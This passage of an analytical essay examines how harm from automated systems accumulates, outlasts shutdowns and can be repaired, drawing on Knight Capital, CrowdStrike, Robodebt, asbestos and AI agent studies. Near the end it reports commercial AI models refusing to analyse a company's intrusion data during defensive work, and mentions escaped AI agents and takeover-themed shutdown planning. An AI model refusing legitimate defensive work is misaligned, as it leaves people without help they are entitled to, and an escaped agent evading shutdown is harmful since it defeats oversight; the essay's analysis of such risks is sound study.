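Harm can also flow too fast for people to stop it in time, even when they are watching it happen. Knight Capital was a stockbroker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes, an average of roughly $10 million a minute. These details come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), with which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, settled the case.

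Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares the function had bought or sold, and did not test whether the function would still stop when an order was complete. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused the signal that had once activated the old function. When orders carrying that signal arrived on 1 August, they activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete.

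The 212 customer orders that went through the old function produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. After stopping the router, Knight still had those positions and took the loss on them.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent all of it before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails naming the router and an error, but nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly trace it because the account collected trades from several sources. The router went on trading while they looked. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new software from the seven servers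 that had it, which made things worse because the old function was still on those servers and began to run there too.

People who respond to a fast harm have to act before they understand it, so their response may increase the flow of harm. Disconnecting Knight's system immediately would have been crude but safe. The SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

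### Limits set beforehand

A 30-minute alert like the one OpenAI promised would have reached Knight's staff after two thirds of the 45 minutes had passed. When a system can do harm in minutes, people can limit the damage only through decisions they make in advance. They can cap how fast the system acts, connect it to an automatic cut-off, release it in stages, or require approval before it does anything irreversible.

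A rate cap is the easiest of these to calculate. If a system can harm at most r people a day, the harm before a stop cannot exceed r × L, however badly the system fails. Suppose a faulty update would make the benefits checker penalise every claimant overnight, and the agency needs two days to notice and switch it off. With a cap of 150 penalties a day, at most 300 people would receive one. An agency can also set the cap by dividing the harm it is willing to risk by the time it needs to stop the system. The cap will rarely be as low as safety alone would suggest, because it must leave room for the system's legitimate work.

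An automatic cut-off removes human delay from the stop lag. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up on 1 August, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average speed, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to know them. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A simple comparison would have been enough, because 212 orders went in and millions came out. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group.

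Cut-offs of this kind catch departures from normal, so they miss a harm that has been part of normal operation since the first day. The benefits checker's 1,000 wrong penalties a month come to about 33 a day, which would trigger neither the cap of 150 nor an alarm for unusual volumes. Automatic limits deal with sudden harm, but to find slow harm the agency still has to check whether individual decisions are right.

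In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small group and extends it to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. Harm that would have come all at once then starts small and grows, so a stop with the same lag prevents much more of it. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to a random 1% of machines and waited two hours, the same 78-minute response would have limited the crashes to about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

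CrowdStrike already released Falcon's software this way, starting with its own computers and then moving to early adopters. It had not done the same with the detection rules because it regarded them as configuration, not code. Rule updates now pass through successive "rings" of machines, with a waiting period after each, and customers can choose to receive them early, late or not at all. Meyers told Congress that a customer who delays an update also goes without the latest information about threats. Under Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), other security companies must also release updates to Windows machines gradually and monitor the effects. A Microsoft vice president said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that a company that fails to meet the requirements can't be a partner and loses access to the systems concerned.

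This lesson was available years earlier. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that another security company, Symantec, crashed its customers' machines with a faulty update in 2007 and then began releasing updates incrementally.

Staging works only if the fault appears in the early groups before the next group begins. Knight also installed its new software in stages, a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the orders that would reveal the missing installation on the eighth server did not arrive until 1 August. Nobody checked that server, and the SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the whole event.

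Staging a rollout can delay the discovery of a slow harm. If the agency first tries its checker on a twentieth of claimants, 50 people a month receive wrong penalties, and the 3,000 cases that reveal the pattern take 60 months to accumulate. An agency that waits for complaints would see few during the pilot and extend the checker to everyone. It would learn far more by having caseworkers re-examine a few hundred of the pilot's decisions.

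Requiring approval before irreversible acts slows a system to the speed of the people who approve them. That is practical for a checker that issues a few thousand penalties a month. Knight could not have had people approve individual trades, which came at about 1,500 a second, but it could have required approval for any increase in its total position beyond a set amount. The approver also needs the time and information to refuse. A caseworker who signs 400 penalties a day would probably approve most of the wrong ones.

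### Damage thresholds

So far each wrong penalty has counted the same, but sometimes the damage jumps when the stock of harm passes a certain level. Suppose the service that hears benefit appeals can cope with up to 30,000 wrongly penalised people. Beyond that it breaks down and everybody else's appeals stall as well, which does as much harm as another 40,000 wrong penalties. With a constant flow, the checker reaches this threshold at month 30. Over its life it does harm equivalent to 100,000 wrong penalties, 60,000 directly and 40,000 through the breakdown.

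A stop at month 29 spares 31,000 people and also prevents the breakdown of the appeals service, so it prevents 71% of the harm. A stop at month 31 spares 29,000 people but comes too late to prevent the breakdown, so it prevents 29%. The constant-flow formula gives 52% and 48%. Because it leaves out the threshold, it understates the value of a stop just before the threshold and overstates the value of a stop just after it. The two-month delay adds harm equivalent to 42,000 penalties, compared with 2,000 at the average rate.

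Knight's loss also did disproportionate harm once it passed a certain size. In October 2011 one of the firm's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight absorbed the loss and carried on. At the average rate of August 2012, a stop within the first minute would have left it with a loss of about that size. The full 45 minutes left it with what the SEC called "significant net capital problems", meaning trouble keeping the reserves that brokers must hold, and pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Somewhere in between, the loss became large enough to threaten the firm's survival, and the minute in which that happened did much more harm than the $10 million or so lost in an average minute.

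To avoid crossing a known threshold, people have to act some way before it. If the agency needs three months to switch off its checker, it has to start by the time 27,000 people have received wrong penalties. The SEC's rule for brokers similarly requires limits that block orders before a firm's exposure exceeds a preset amount.

More often nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose the appeals service is equally likely to break down at any point up to 60,000 penalties. The chance of a breakdown in any given month, as judged from the start, is then one in sixty, which adds an expected 667 penalties' worth of harm to that month's 1,000 penalties. The expected harm is the same every month, so the preventable share is again 1 − L/T, but each month of delay adds two thirds more expected harm than the penalties alone would.

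The agency can update its estimate as time passes. If it can see at month 48 that the appeals service is still working, the threshold must lie somewhere in the remaining 12,000 penalties, and the chance of reaching it in the next month has risen to one in twelve. Another month's delay then causes expected harm equivalent to about 4,300 penalties, more than four times the number the checker will issue in that month. As long as officials have good reason to think that the service will break before 60,000 penalties, each month without a breakdown raises the risk for the next. Four years without a breakdown would be evidence that the service can cope if the threshold might also lie beyond 60,000 or not exist at all.

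## Which accumulated harm can be undone

So far, the model has not included recovery for claimants whom the benefits checker wrongly penalised, so the stock of harm could rise or level off but never fall. In practice, some claimants win an appeal or get their money back, so the stock has an outflow as well as an inflow. The rate of that outflow affects the value of a shutdown.

Pollution economists often assume that a fixed fraction of the stock disappears each year. The University of Bologna's *Persistency & irreversibility in reference to climate change*, a set of extracts from economics textbooks, gives an example in which 100 units of a pollutant enter the air each year and 2% of the stock dissipates. After 100 years the air holds 4,337 units, less than half of the 10,000 emitted. If emissions continued, the stock would level off at 5,000 units, where the 2% lost each year equals the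 100 units added.

The same rule works for harm that heals, or that somebody repairs, at a steady rate:

dS/dt = h − d × S

The left side is the speed at which the stock changes. On the right, h is the flow of new harm and d is the healing rate, the fraction of the stock that heals or gets repaired per month. If the stock starts at zero and h and d stay constant, the solution is:

S(t) = (h/d) × (1 − e^(−dt))

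The stock climbs quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling of h/d, where healing keeps pace with new harm. A stop at month L sets h to zero, and from then on the stock decays:

S(t) = S(L) × e^(−d(t − L))

Once no new harm is added, half of the stock heals in about 0.693/d, the half-life of harm. The average case lasts 1/d, which is longer than the half-life because some cases take much longer to heal.

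Suppose wrong penalties have a half-life of six months. Then d is about 0.116 a month, the ceiling is just under 8,700 people, and the stock at month 48 is about 8,600. If the agency stops the checker then, the stock halves twice over the next year, to about 2,200. If wrong penalties are never undone, the stock is 48,000 at month 48 and still 48,000 a year after the checker stops.

With the six-month half-life, the number of people in hardship is near its ceiling and rises by only about 100 in the year before month 48. An official who watches that number might conclude that the problem is under control, although the checker is still harming 1,000 new people a month. By month 48 it has harmed 48,000 people, about 39,400 of whom have recovered.

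### Why lasting harm cuts both ways

When harm lasts, a late stop prevents a smaller share of the harm still to come, because many earlier victims go on suffering whatever the agency does. But each case the stop prevents would also have lasted longer, so preventing it is worth more.

Both effects show up if the agency counts months of hardship instead of people. At month 48, the hardship still to come consists of the rest of the existing cases plus the whole of the 12,000 cases that the checker would cause before retirement. With a constant healing rate, an old case has as long to run, on average, as a new one. The share of the remaining hardship that a stop prevents is therefore the number of future cases divided by future and existing cases together:

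h(T − L) / [h(T − L) + S(L)]

| Half-life of harm | Stock at month 48 | Stock a year after the stop | Average length of a case | Share of remaining hardship prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,400 | Almost none | 1.4 months | 89% |
| 6 months | 8,600 | 2,200 | 8.7 months | 58% |
| 2 years | 26,000 | 18,400 | 35 months | 32% |
| Never heals | 48,000 | 48,000 | Rest of the person's life | 20% |

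The last row ignores the fact that earlier victims have slightly less of their lives left.

The share falls from one row of the table to the next, while the amount of hardship prevented rises. Preventing 12,000 cases avoids about 104,000 months of hardship if the half-life is six months, and 4.3 million months, about forty times as much, if each case would have lasted another thirty years. As with the preventable share, a decision about stopping should rest on the amount of hardship prevented rather than the share.

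The pollution example supports the same conclusion. Each unit of pollution in the air does $1 million of damage a year, and eliminating emissions costs $1.5 billion a year. The net benefit of eliminating them is much larger if 1% of the stock dissipates annually than if 4% does.

### Stopping and repairing

A shutdown reduces h, the flow of new harm. Refunds, corrected records and medical treatment reduce the stock S, either by raising d or by removing people from S directly. *Managing the quality of a resource with stock and flow controls* (Keohane, Van Roy and Zeckhauser, 2007) examines what to do when both kinds of measure are available. It uses "abatement" for reducing the flow of damage and "restoration" for repairing accumulated damage.

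Maintenance and weight limits slow the decay of the Longfellow Bridge between Cambridge and Boston, but eventually the city has to replace it. Restoration often has a high fixed cost. Cleaning a contaminated site usually means hauling the soil away, which costs about the same however dirty the soil is. It therefore makes sense to let quality fall to a certain level and then restore everything at once. Abatement, such as filling cracks in a bridge, loses its value shortly before the restoration because the bridge will soon be replaced anyway.

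Some of this applies to the benefits checker. Once the agency has written a program to find every penalty that rests on faulty records, correcting 48,000 records takes little more work than correcting 8,000. The advice to wait applies less well. Keohane and colleagues count the loss that society suffers while quality is low, and for people who can't pay their rent that loss is heavy enough to justify repairing early. Their model also assumes that the manager can bring the resource back to full quality from any state. A wrong penalty issued a week before the refunds would hardly matter if a refund fully restored the claimant, but it doesn't do that for someone who has already lost a home.

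Stopping the checker also makes repair quicker. Suppose none of the harm resolves by itself and the agency's team can correct 1,000 cases a month. While the checker runs, the team only keeps up with new cases, and the stock stays at 48,000. After a stop, the same team would clear the stock in four years, and a team four times the size would take one year.

Late in a system's life, a delay in repair can do more harm than a delay in stopping. At month 48, starting the repairs a month later leaves 48,000 people in hardship for an extra month. Stopping the checker a month later adds 1,000 cases, which do more harm than the delayed repair only if each lasts more than 48 months before the team reaches it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes, but customers remember the days of repair that followed.

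Someone must find out that the harm happened and who suffered it before anyone can repair it. If the agency discovers the wrong penalties at month 70, ten months after retiring the checker, there is nothing left to stop. But the agency may still owe 60,000 people money, and it can pay them if it kept records that identify them and can still reach them. Detection and the system's logs therefore remain useful even when a shutdown can no longer prevent any harm.

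### What "irreversible" means

If d cannot rise above zero, no repair team can help. People call such harm irreversible, but the word has several meanings. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. For example, a claimant who spends an afternoon on the phone to the benefits agency cannot get that afternoon back. A definition that covers every loss doesn't help to sort harms, so a useful one must be narrower.

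The strictest requirement is that restoration be physically impossible. Death meets it, and d is then zero whatever anybody spends.

More often, restoration is possible but costs too much. Sunstein suggests that irreversibility is a matter of degree and that it is more useful to ask what a reversal would cost; even lost forests can grow back, at considerable expense. Suppose the checker had overwritten old income records, and caseworkers could rebuild them only from paper payslips, at two days' work per claimant. The healing rate would stay at zero until somebody decided to pay for the work. Whether this harm is irreversible depends on the agency's budget and how much it values the claimants' recovery.

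Money can also compensate for a loss without undoing it. A claimant who became ill with worry may receive a fair payment but has still been ill. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) calls such losses incommensurable, meaning that they differ in kind from money and have no real substitute. An example from the environmental ethics he discusses is that an artificial watercourse does not replace a wild river. He adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough. In the stock equation, compensating the claimant leaves the stock of illness unchanged and adds a benefit that is counted separately.

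*The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each only describes or also evaluates. The same question is worth asking when an official calls a harm irreversible. The official may mean that the harm is impossible to undo, which is a factual claim, or that undoing it would be too costly, which also involves a decision about what the victims are owed.

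Scientists are not much more careful with the word "irreversible". In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) found that about three quarters of the 91 articles that made substantive use of the two concepts did not define them. In some articles, "irreversible" referred to a final end, such as extinction, which Buhr and colleagues call the categorical sense. In others, it had a relative sense, describing a change that is irreversible on a human timescale but might reverse over a longer one.

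Irreversible harm isn't always serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein notes, but people don't take special precautions to prevent it.

### Robodebt

The closest real counterpart to the benefits checker is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used an automated rule rather than machine learning, but it made false findings against a huge number of people, and attempts to repair the harm have now lasted longer than the scheme did. The fullest recent account is Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment in which a federal judge approved compensation for the scheme's victims.

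The false debts came from a method called income averaging. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported at the time. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, claims benefits in the second half, and truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. The system then counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and calculates an overpayment.

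The person then had to explain the discrepancy. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), so the explanation could depend on payslips several years old. The government claimed a debt from anyone who did not explain the discrepancy sufficiently. It collected by cutting future benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

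Most of the stop lag came after discovery. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and a tribunal later rejected it in numerous cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme's unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. Instead, the scheme ran for almost three more years. If the flow of false debts had been constant over the 52 months, stopping at the start of 2017 would have prevented about 65% of them. The true figure is probably higher because, according to a summary of the Commission's report, the scheme began as a pilot and later expanded.

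Even suicides did not shorten the lag. Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that the Commission found the deaths may have led to internal reviews of the individual cases, but not to a wider review of how the departments were raising debts.

In 2020 the government agreed to repay the wrongly raised debts, according to SBS News' *$548.5 million*. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* refers to debts that have since been refunded or reduced to zero. Felicity Button, a nurse and one of the people who brought the case, had A$11,571 taken from her bank account in 2017 and found out when her card was declined at her baby's doctor's appointment. She got the money back, but told SBS News that the experience had left her doubting whether she was a good enough mother.

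Compensation for harm beyond the money collected took much longer. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million, less than A$300 for each person the government had collected from. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. They supported the allegation that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two victims applied in 2024 to appeal against the old settlement, the government negotiated, and on 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. The documents came out years after the scheme had ended, too late to prevent any false debts, but they led to a compensation fund more than four times the size of the original settlement.

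People from whom the government collected money on false debts can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, and some others can receive A$1,000 if they show they suffered a loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia, Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the fund, expects to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 and start the individual ones in mid-2028, so someone who received a false debt in 2015 may wait 13 years for an individual payment.

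Many victims will receive nothing from the new fund because they did not register. Services Australia sent notices in November 2025 by post, email, text message and online inbox. About 116,000 people had registered by the time of the judgment, out of a group that SBS News put at up to 471,000. Not everyone in the group was eligible, so the shortfall is smaller than these figures suggest. One objector told the court that many victims were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to register, since the 2021 settlement had not required it.

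| Harm | What the government has done or agreed to do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Money collected on false debts | Refund it, and cancel false debts still unpaid | The time people spent without it |
| Distress, illness and further losses | Pay A$112 million, then another A$475 million | Illness and lost years |
| Deaths connected with the debts | Pay funeral costs to estates, and compensate bereaved people who became mentally ill | The deaths |

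The harms in the table heal at very different rates. A refund can reduce the stock of missing money to zero in a day, once somebody decides to pay. The stock of deaths never falls. Distress heals slowly and only partly, and compensation makes it easier to bear but doesn't remove it. More than six years after the scheme stopped, Beach wrote that the suffering was "immeasurable and ongoing".

### A threshold for irreversible harm

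In *Beyond Remediation*, Duseja (2026) proposes that irreversibility should determine how governments regulate AI. Duseja argues that existing rules work well for harm that people can repair afterwards, but that regulators need an explicit threshold, the "systemic irreversibility baseline", for harm that people can't repair. Harm is "effectively irreversible" if nobody can feasibly restore the affected person or institution to functional equivalence "within governance-relevant time horizons". Duseja is concerned with synthetic misinformation, AI-generated defamation and the loss of jobs to automation.

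Harm below the threshold would go through ordinary remedies. Suppliers would be strictly liable for irreversible but localised harm, meaning they would pay whether or not they were at fault. Systemic irreversible harm would call for safeguards built in beforehand, such as traceable human oversight and records of where content came from. Job losses caused by automation that works as intended would be left to economic policy.

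The definition uses "irreversible" in the relative sense and treats "impossible" and "too costly" alike, since restoration is not feasible in either case. Its results therefore depend on the chosen horizon. If a harm has a half-life of ten years, 71% of it remains after five years and 13% after thirty. A minister thinking about the next election would put that harm above the threshold, while someone planning a pension system might not. It is also unclear whether a person who is still ill but has been fairly compensated has reached functional equivalence.

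Robodebt is a harder case. Its financial harm was restorable and would go through ordinary remedies. The deaths were irreversible, but each was a localised loss to one family, so the proposal would seem to assign them to strict liability, which pays out after the event. The prospect of liability may deter some suppliers, but the proposal would require advance safeguards for harms such as misinformation, which does fade, though perhaps slowly. Duseja could reply that false debts raised against 433,000 people amount to a systemic harm. In that case, the scale of a harm matters more than its irreversibility in deciding which rules apply. The proposal does get the timing right, because it makes regulators ask, before anyone has suffered a harm, whether it can be undone.

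### Repair by AI agents

Much of the repair work after Robodebt consisted of finding and correcting records, which software can do quickly. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an AI agent that operates a computer should clean up after causing harm. In one scenario, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. To recover, it deletes the message, checks who still has access to the file, shares it again in the right channel and tells the people concerned.

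Li and colleagues first studied what people regard as a good recovery. They used a language model to write 775 scenarios and several recovery plans for each. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. The researchers drew eight criteria from these explanations, including speed, focus, side harms and prevention of recurrence. They then collected 1,130 judgments about which of two plans was better. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough or long-term ones. In stock-and-flow terms, they cared more about reducing the existing stock of harm quickly than about reducing the future flow.

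The researchers trained a small model on these judgments to score recovery plans. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop in which an agent has already done some harm, such as exposing personal data or running malicious code, and has 15 or 50 steps to deal with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, wrote ten plans for each task, and the researchers used the scoring model to choose which one it carried out. Human judges compared the results with those of Claude working alone. The version with the scoring model rated 120 points higher on a chess-style scale, which means judges would prefer it about 67% of the time. In another version, the researchers used a general-purpose model to choose the plan, with the eight criteria as written instructions. That version gained 75 points, which means judges would prefer it 61% of the time. Both versions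 had their largest advantage over Claude alone when limited to 15 steps.

These scores measure which recovery people preferred, not how much of the harm it undid. Deleting a message from a public channel does not make colleagues forget what they read, and Li and colleagues accept that some damage is irreversible. They also assumed that something else had already detected the harm, but detection and disclosure were slow in Robodebt and the Medicare breach. When two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people have different values, although some of the judges may have found the plans hard to assess.

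Preferring quick, targeted fixes would be a mistake while a system is still running. An agent that refunded each wrong penalty within a day would keep the benefits checker's stock of missing money close to zero, but claimants would still receive 1,000 false accusations a month.

### Adding up unlike harms

All these calculations treat harm as a single quantity, but critics can fairly object that deaths, lost money and lost trust have no common unit.

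Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, offer some support for the objection. They divide harm into more than 66 types in eleven categories, including physical, psychological, financial and reputational harm. For each category, they asked whether removing it would leave some harms that couldn't be described using the other categories without losing part of their moral meaning. They concluded that it would in every case. This is a reasoned judgment rather than a measurement, since they applied the test to their own categories. Still, it seems that restating a bereavement as a financial loss would leave out most of what matters.

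The best reply is to keep a separate stock for each kind of harm, with its own flow, healing rate and unit. Suppose the checker puts 1,000 people a month into financial hardship, with a half-life of six months. It also makes 50 people a month ill, with a half-life of two years, and contributes to one death every two months. These three stocks develop quite differently after the checker is shut down at month 48.

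| Stock | At month 48 | Two years after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| People short of money | 8,600 | 540 |
| People ill | 1,300 | 650 |
| Deaths | 24 | 24 |

Adding the rows together would give a total that falls from about 9,900 to 1,200, a drop of 88%. Reporting that figure would make the damage sound almost over, although half of the people who were ill at the time of the shutdown are still ill and the deaths are permanent. Trust can also have its own stock if the agency can find something to count, such as the number of people who are entitled to benefits but no longer dare to claim them.

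Keeping a separate stock for each kind of harm is enough for many decisions. Switching off the checker reduces the flow into every stock, so an earlier stop limits every kind of harm, and nobody has to decide how many missed payments equal a death. The agency does have to compare different kinds of harm when it weighs the stop against its cost C or divides a limited budget between refunds and medical care. Sunstein argues that goods can be incommensurable without being infinitely valuable. People regularly trade unlike goods against each other, and can do so while recognizing that the goods differ in kind.

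The Robodebt settlement required such a trade. Beach wrote that no payment could ever be adequate for the suffering, and in the same judgment he approved a limit of A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. He defended the limit by saying that the fund was finite. The limit reflects how much money was available, so nobody should later use it as the price of an illness.

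## Harm that continues after the system is off

In every example so far, the stock of harm stayed level or shrank once the system was off. But both the harm and the number of known victims can keep rising after a shutdown. Some harm takes years to show, so people keep discovering cases that the system caused while it was running, even though the shutdown prevented new ones. Other harm spreads without the system, as when one office copies a false record from another. This causes new damage after the shutdown, and ending it requires further action.

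### Latent harm

Suppose the benefits checker turns each wrong penalty into a debt on the claimant's credit file, and the claimant first hears of it 24 months later, when a debt collector writes. If the agency stops the checker at month 48, it has harmed 48,000 people, but only those it penalised in the first 24 months know about it. The other 24,000 cases are latent harm, which the checker has already caused but nobody can see yet. For a constant flow h, a delay of τ months before harm shows, and a stop at month L (later than τ):

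visible cases at the stop = h(L − τ)

latent cases at the stop = hτ

Collectors keep sending 1,000 letters a month for two years after the checker issues its last penalty, until month 72, and the number of known victims doubles in that time. The same number of letters would have gone out in those two years if the agency had left the checker on, so anyone who judges the stop by the number of new complaints will see no effect during that period. The 12,000 people whom the stop spared would have heard from a collector between months 72 and 84.

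Complaints can even increase after the stop. Each month's letters reflect the penalties of two years before, so if wrong penalties had been doubling every year, as with the growing checker described earlier, letters would rise from about 450 a month at the stop to 1,800 a month two years later. A rising count therefore doesn't show that the stop failed. The agency can check by sorting cases by penalty date instead of complaint date. If no penalty is dated after month 48, the stop worked. A penalty dated month 50 would mean that a copy of the checker was still running somewhere.

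Latency also lengthens the stop lag. If it takes 3,000 known cases to reveal a pattern, the pattern now appears at month 27 instead of month 3, and the preventable share drops from 95% to 55%. With a delay of 60 months or more, the agency would retire the checker before the first complaint arrived, so someone would have to find the errors by re-examining decisions.

Some latent harm, but not all, can be prevented before it reaches people. Once the agency knows about the problem, it can use the delay to look up the 24,000 people who have not yet had a letter, cancel their debts and correct their credit files before a collector contacts them.

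### Asbestos

Asbestos is probably the best-measured case. Its fibres cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that usually appears at least 30 years after exposure and is nearly always fatal. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted 153 mesothelioma deaths in 1968 and an average of about 2,500 a year between 2012 and 2020. The number began to fall only after that, to about 2,200 in 2023, 24 years after the last ban.

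The asbestos bans would have looked like a failure for decades if judged by annual deaths. In a 1995 article in *The Lancet*, Julian Peto and colleagues instead grouped men's deaths from mesothelioma by year of birth. At any given age, the risk rose with each generation up to men born around 1948 and then fell, probably because younger men had less exposure at work. The risk was already lower for these younger men while total annual deaths were still rising.

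Peto and colleagues used the same pattern to forecast that deaths among men would peak around 2020 at between 2,700 and 3,300 a year. They got the timing about right, but the peak was nearer 2,100. An estimate of latent harm can be far off even with more than twenty years of death records and a well-understood cause, and nobody has records like that for an AI system.

The asbestos bans ended new use but left the material in many older buildings, where people who drill into walls or replace ceilings can still breathe in the fibres. Some future deaths will therefore come from exposure after 1999, and not only from the latency of earlier exposure, so the flow of harm fell a long way but did not reach zero.

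### When harm breeds more harm

False records can multiply. Suppose that at month 48, just as the agency switches off its checker, other public bodies start copying its files. Each month they make new copies amounting to 10% of the false records in circulation, and staff correct 4%. The stock S now counts false records instead of people, and it changes at this rate:

dS/dt = h + (r − d)S

Here r is the rate at which existing harm produces more, 0.10 a month, and d is the healing rate, 0.04 a month. A stop sets h to zero and leaves (r − d)S. From then on:

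S(t) = S(L) × e^((r − d)(t − L))

After a year with the checker off, the 48,000 false records have grown to 48,000 × e^(0.06 × 12), or about 98,600. The stock doubles roughly every twelve months until every organization that would accept a copy has one.

Reducing r requires measures other than a shutdown, such as blocking the transfers or warning the organizations that receive the files. The table compares the effects of each action one year after it is taken at month 48.

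| Action at month 48 | False records at month 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 116,200 |
| Switch off the checker | 98,600 |
| Block copying but leave the checker on | 39,200 |
| Switch off the checker and block copying | 29,700 |

Stopping the checker prevents about 17,600 false records, which include the 12,000 it would have created and the copies that some of those would have had. Blocking the copying prevents 77,000, so an agency that could do only one of these things at month 48 should block the copying. With the checker still on, though, the stock would level off at 25,000 for as long as the checker ran, whereas with both measures it shrinks towards zero.

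Spreading harm dies out only if r/d, the number of copies that an average record produces before somebody corrects it, is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same test for infections. In this example r/d is 2.5, so the stock keeps growing even after the checker is turned off. If staff corrected 12% a month instead of 4%, r/d would be about 0.83, and the stock would take about three years to halve after a stop.

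Copies could also expire. At a copying rate of 10% a month, a copy that lasts less than ten months produces fewer than one new copy on average, even if nobody corrects it. An agency that shares records could therefore require recipients to delete each one after six months unless they get it again from the source. The false records would then die out once the source was off.

### Components and processes

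*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Switching off one system ends the wider process only if the other parts depend on that system or somebody can interrupt them too. The benefits checker is one such component. If housing offices look up penalties in its database whenever somebody applies for a home, taking the database offline ends the lookups, but offices that have downloaded a copy will go on turning people away because of penalties they should never have received.

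The harm can continue even if no one in the housing office is making a mistake. The paper draws here on the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, who has argued that accidents can arise from how components interact even when each works as designed. Checking the components one at a time could therefore find no fault.

For this reason the paper treats a shutdown mechanism as part of a larger plan, which has to identify what needs to stop, who can authorise the shutdown and how the remaining components will respond. The paper also writes the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors, including how well people can locate the process, observe it and isolate its parts. It doesn't specify the function, which therefore serves as a checklist rather than a calculation. It also notes that a backup can keep an essential service going during a shutdown, but an extra copy of the harmful process makes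 that process harder to stop.

The paper also describes how a cascade can weaken the response to it. For example, a communications failure can slow the repair crews, which prolongs the failure. In the equation, d would fall as S rose. It would also fall if a team could correct only 2,000 records a month, since that is 4% of 50,000 records but 2% of 100,000.

Four kinds of AI harm can outlast a stop in this way.

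The most ordinary source of harm after a shutdown is an output that somebody has already acted on. If a coding model writes the same security flaw into a thousand programs, withdrawing the model leaves the flaw in all of them. Programmers then spread the flaw when they reuse the code (r) and remove it when they patch the code (d).

Stolen data can also keep causing harm after the agent that took it is switched off, because the shutdown does not bring the data back and anyone who has a copy can make more. A company can cancel a stolen password in minutes, which makes every copy useless, but nobody can cancel a stolen medical history.

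The weights of a model, the numbers it learned in training, are harder to deal with, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish them deliberately, and thieves may take others. A developer that withdraws such a model ends the use on its own servers and no other use. If q is the fraction of the flow that comes from copies within reach, the preventable share for a constant flow becomes:

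preventable share = q × (1 − L/T)

If half the harmful use is on the developer's servers, a shutdown at month 3 of 60 prevents 47.5% of the harm, compared with 95% if all of it is there. The shutdown prevents less if the users who are cut off move to another copy. Feldgoise and colleagues make the related point that responding to an AI agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broad interventions and more coordination among the people who control those interventions.

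This independence from the developer can also help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, the first commercial models it used refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines, where no provider could block the work. An attacker could have run the model the same way, and no provider could have switched it off.

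Finally, one system's output can be used to train another. If the agency trained a fraud detector on the checker's penalties, the detector would keep flagging the same people after the checker was shut down, and the agency would have to retrain it on corrected records to remove that effect.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

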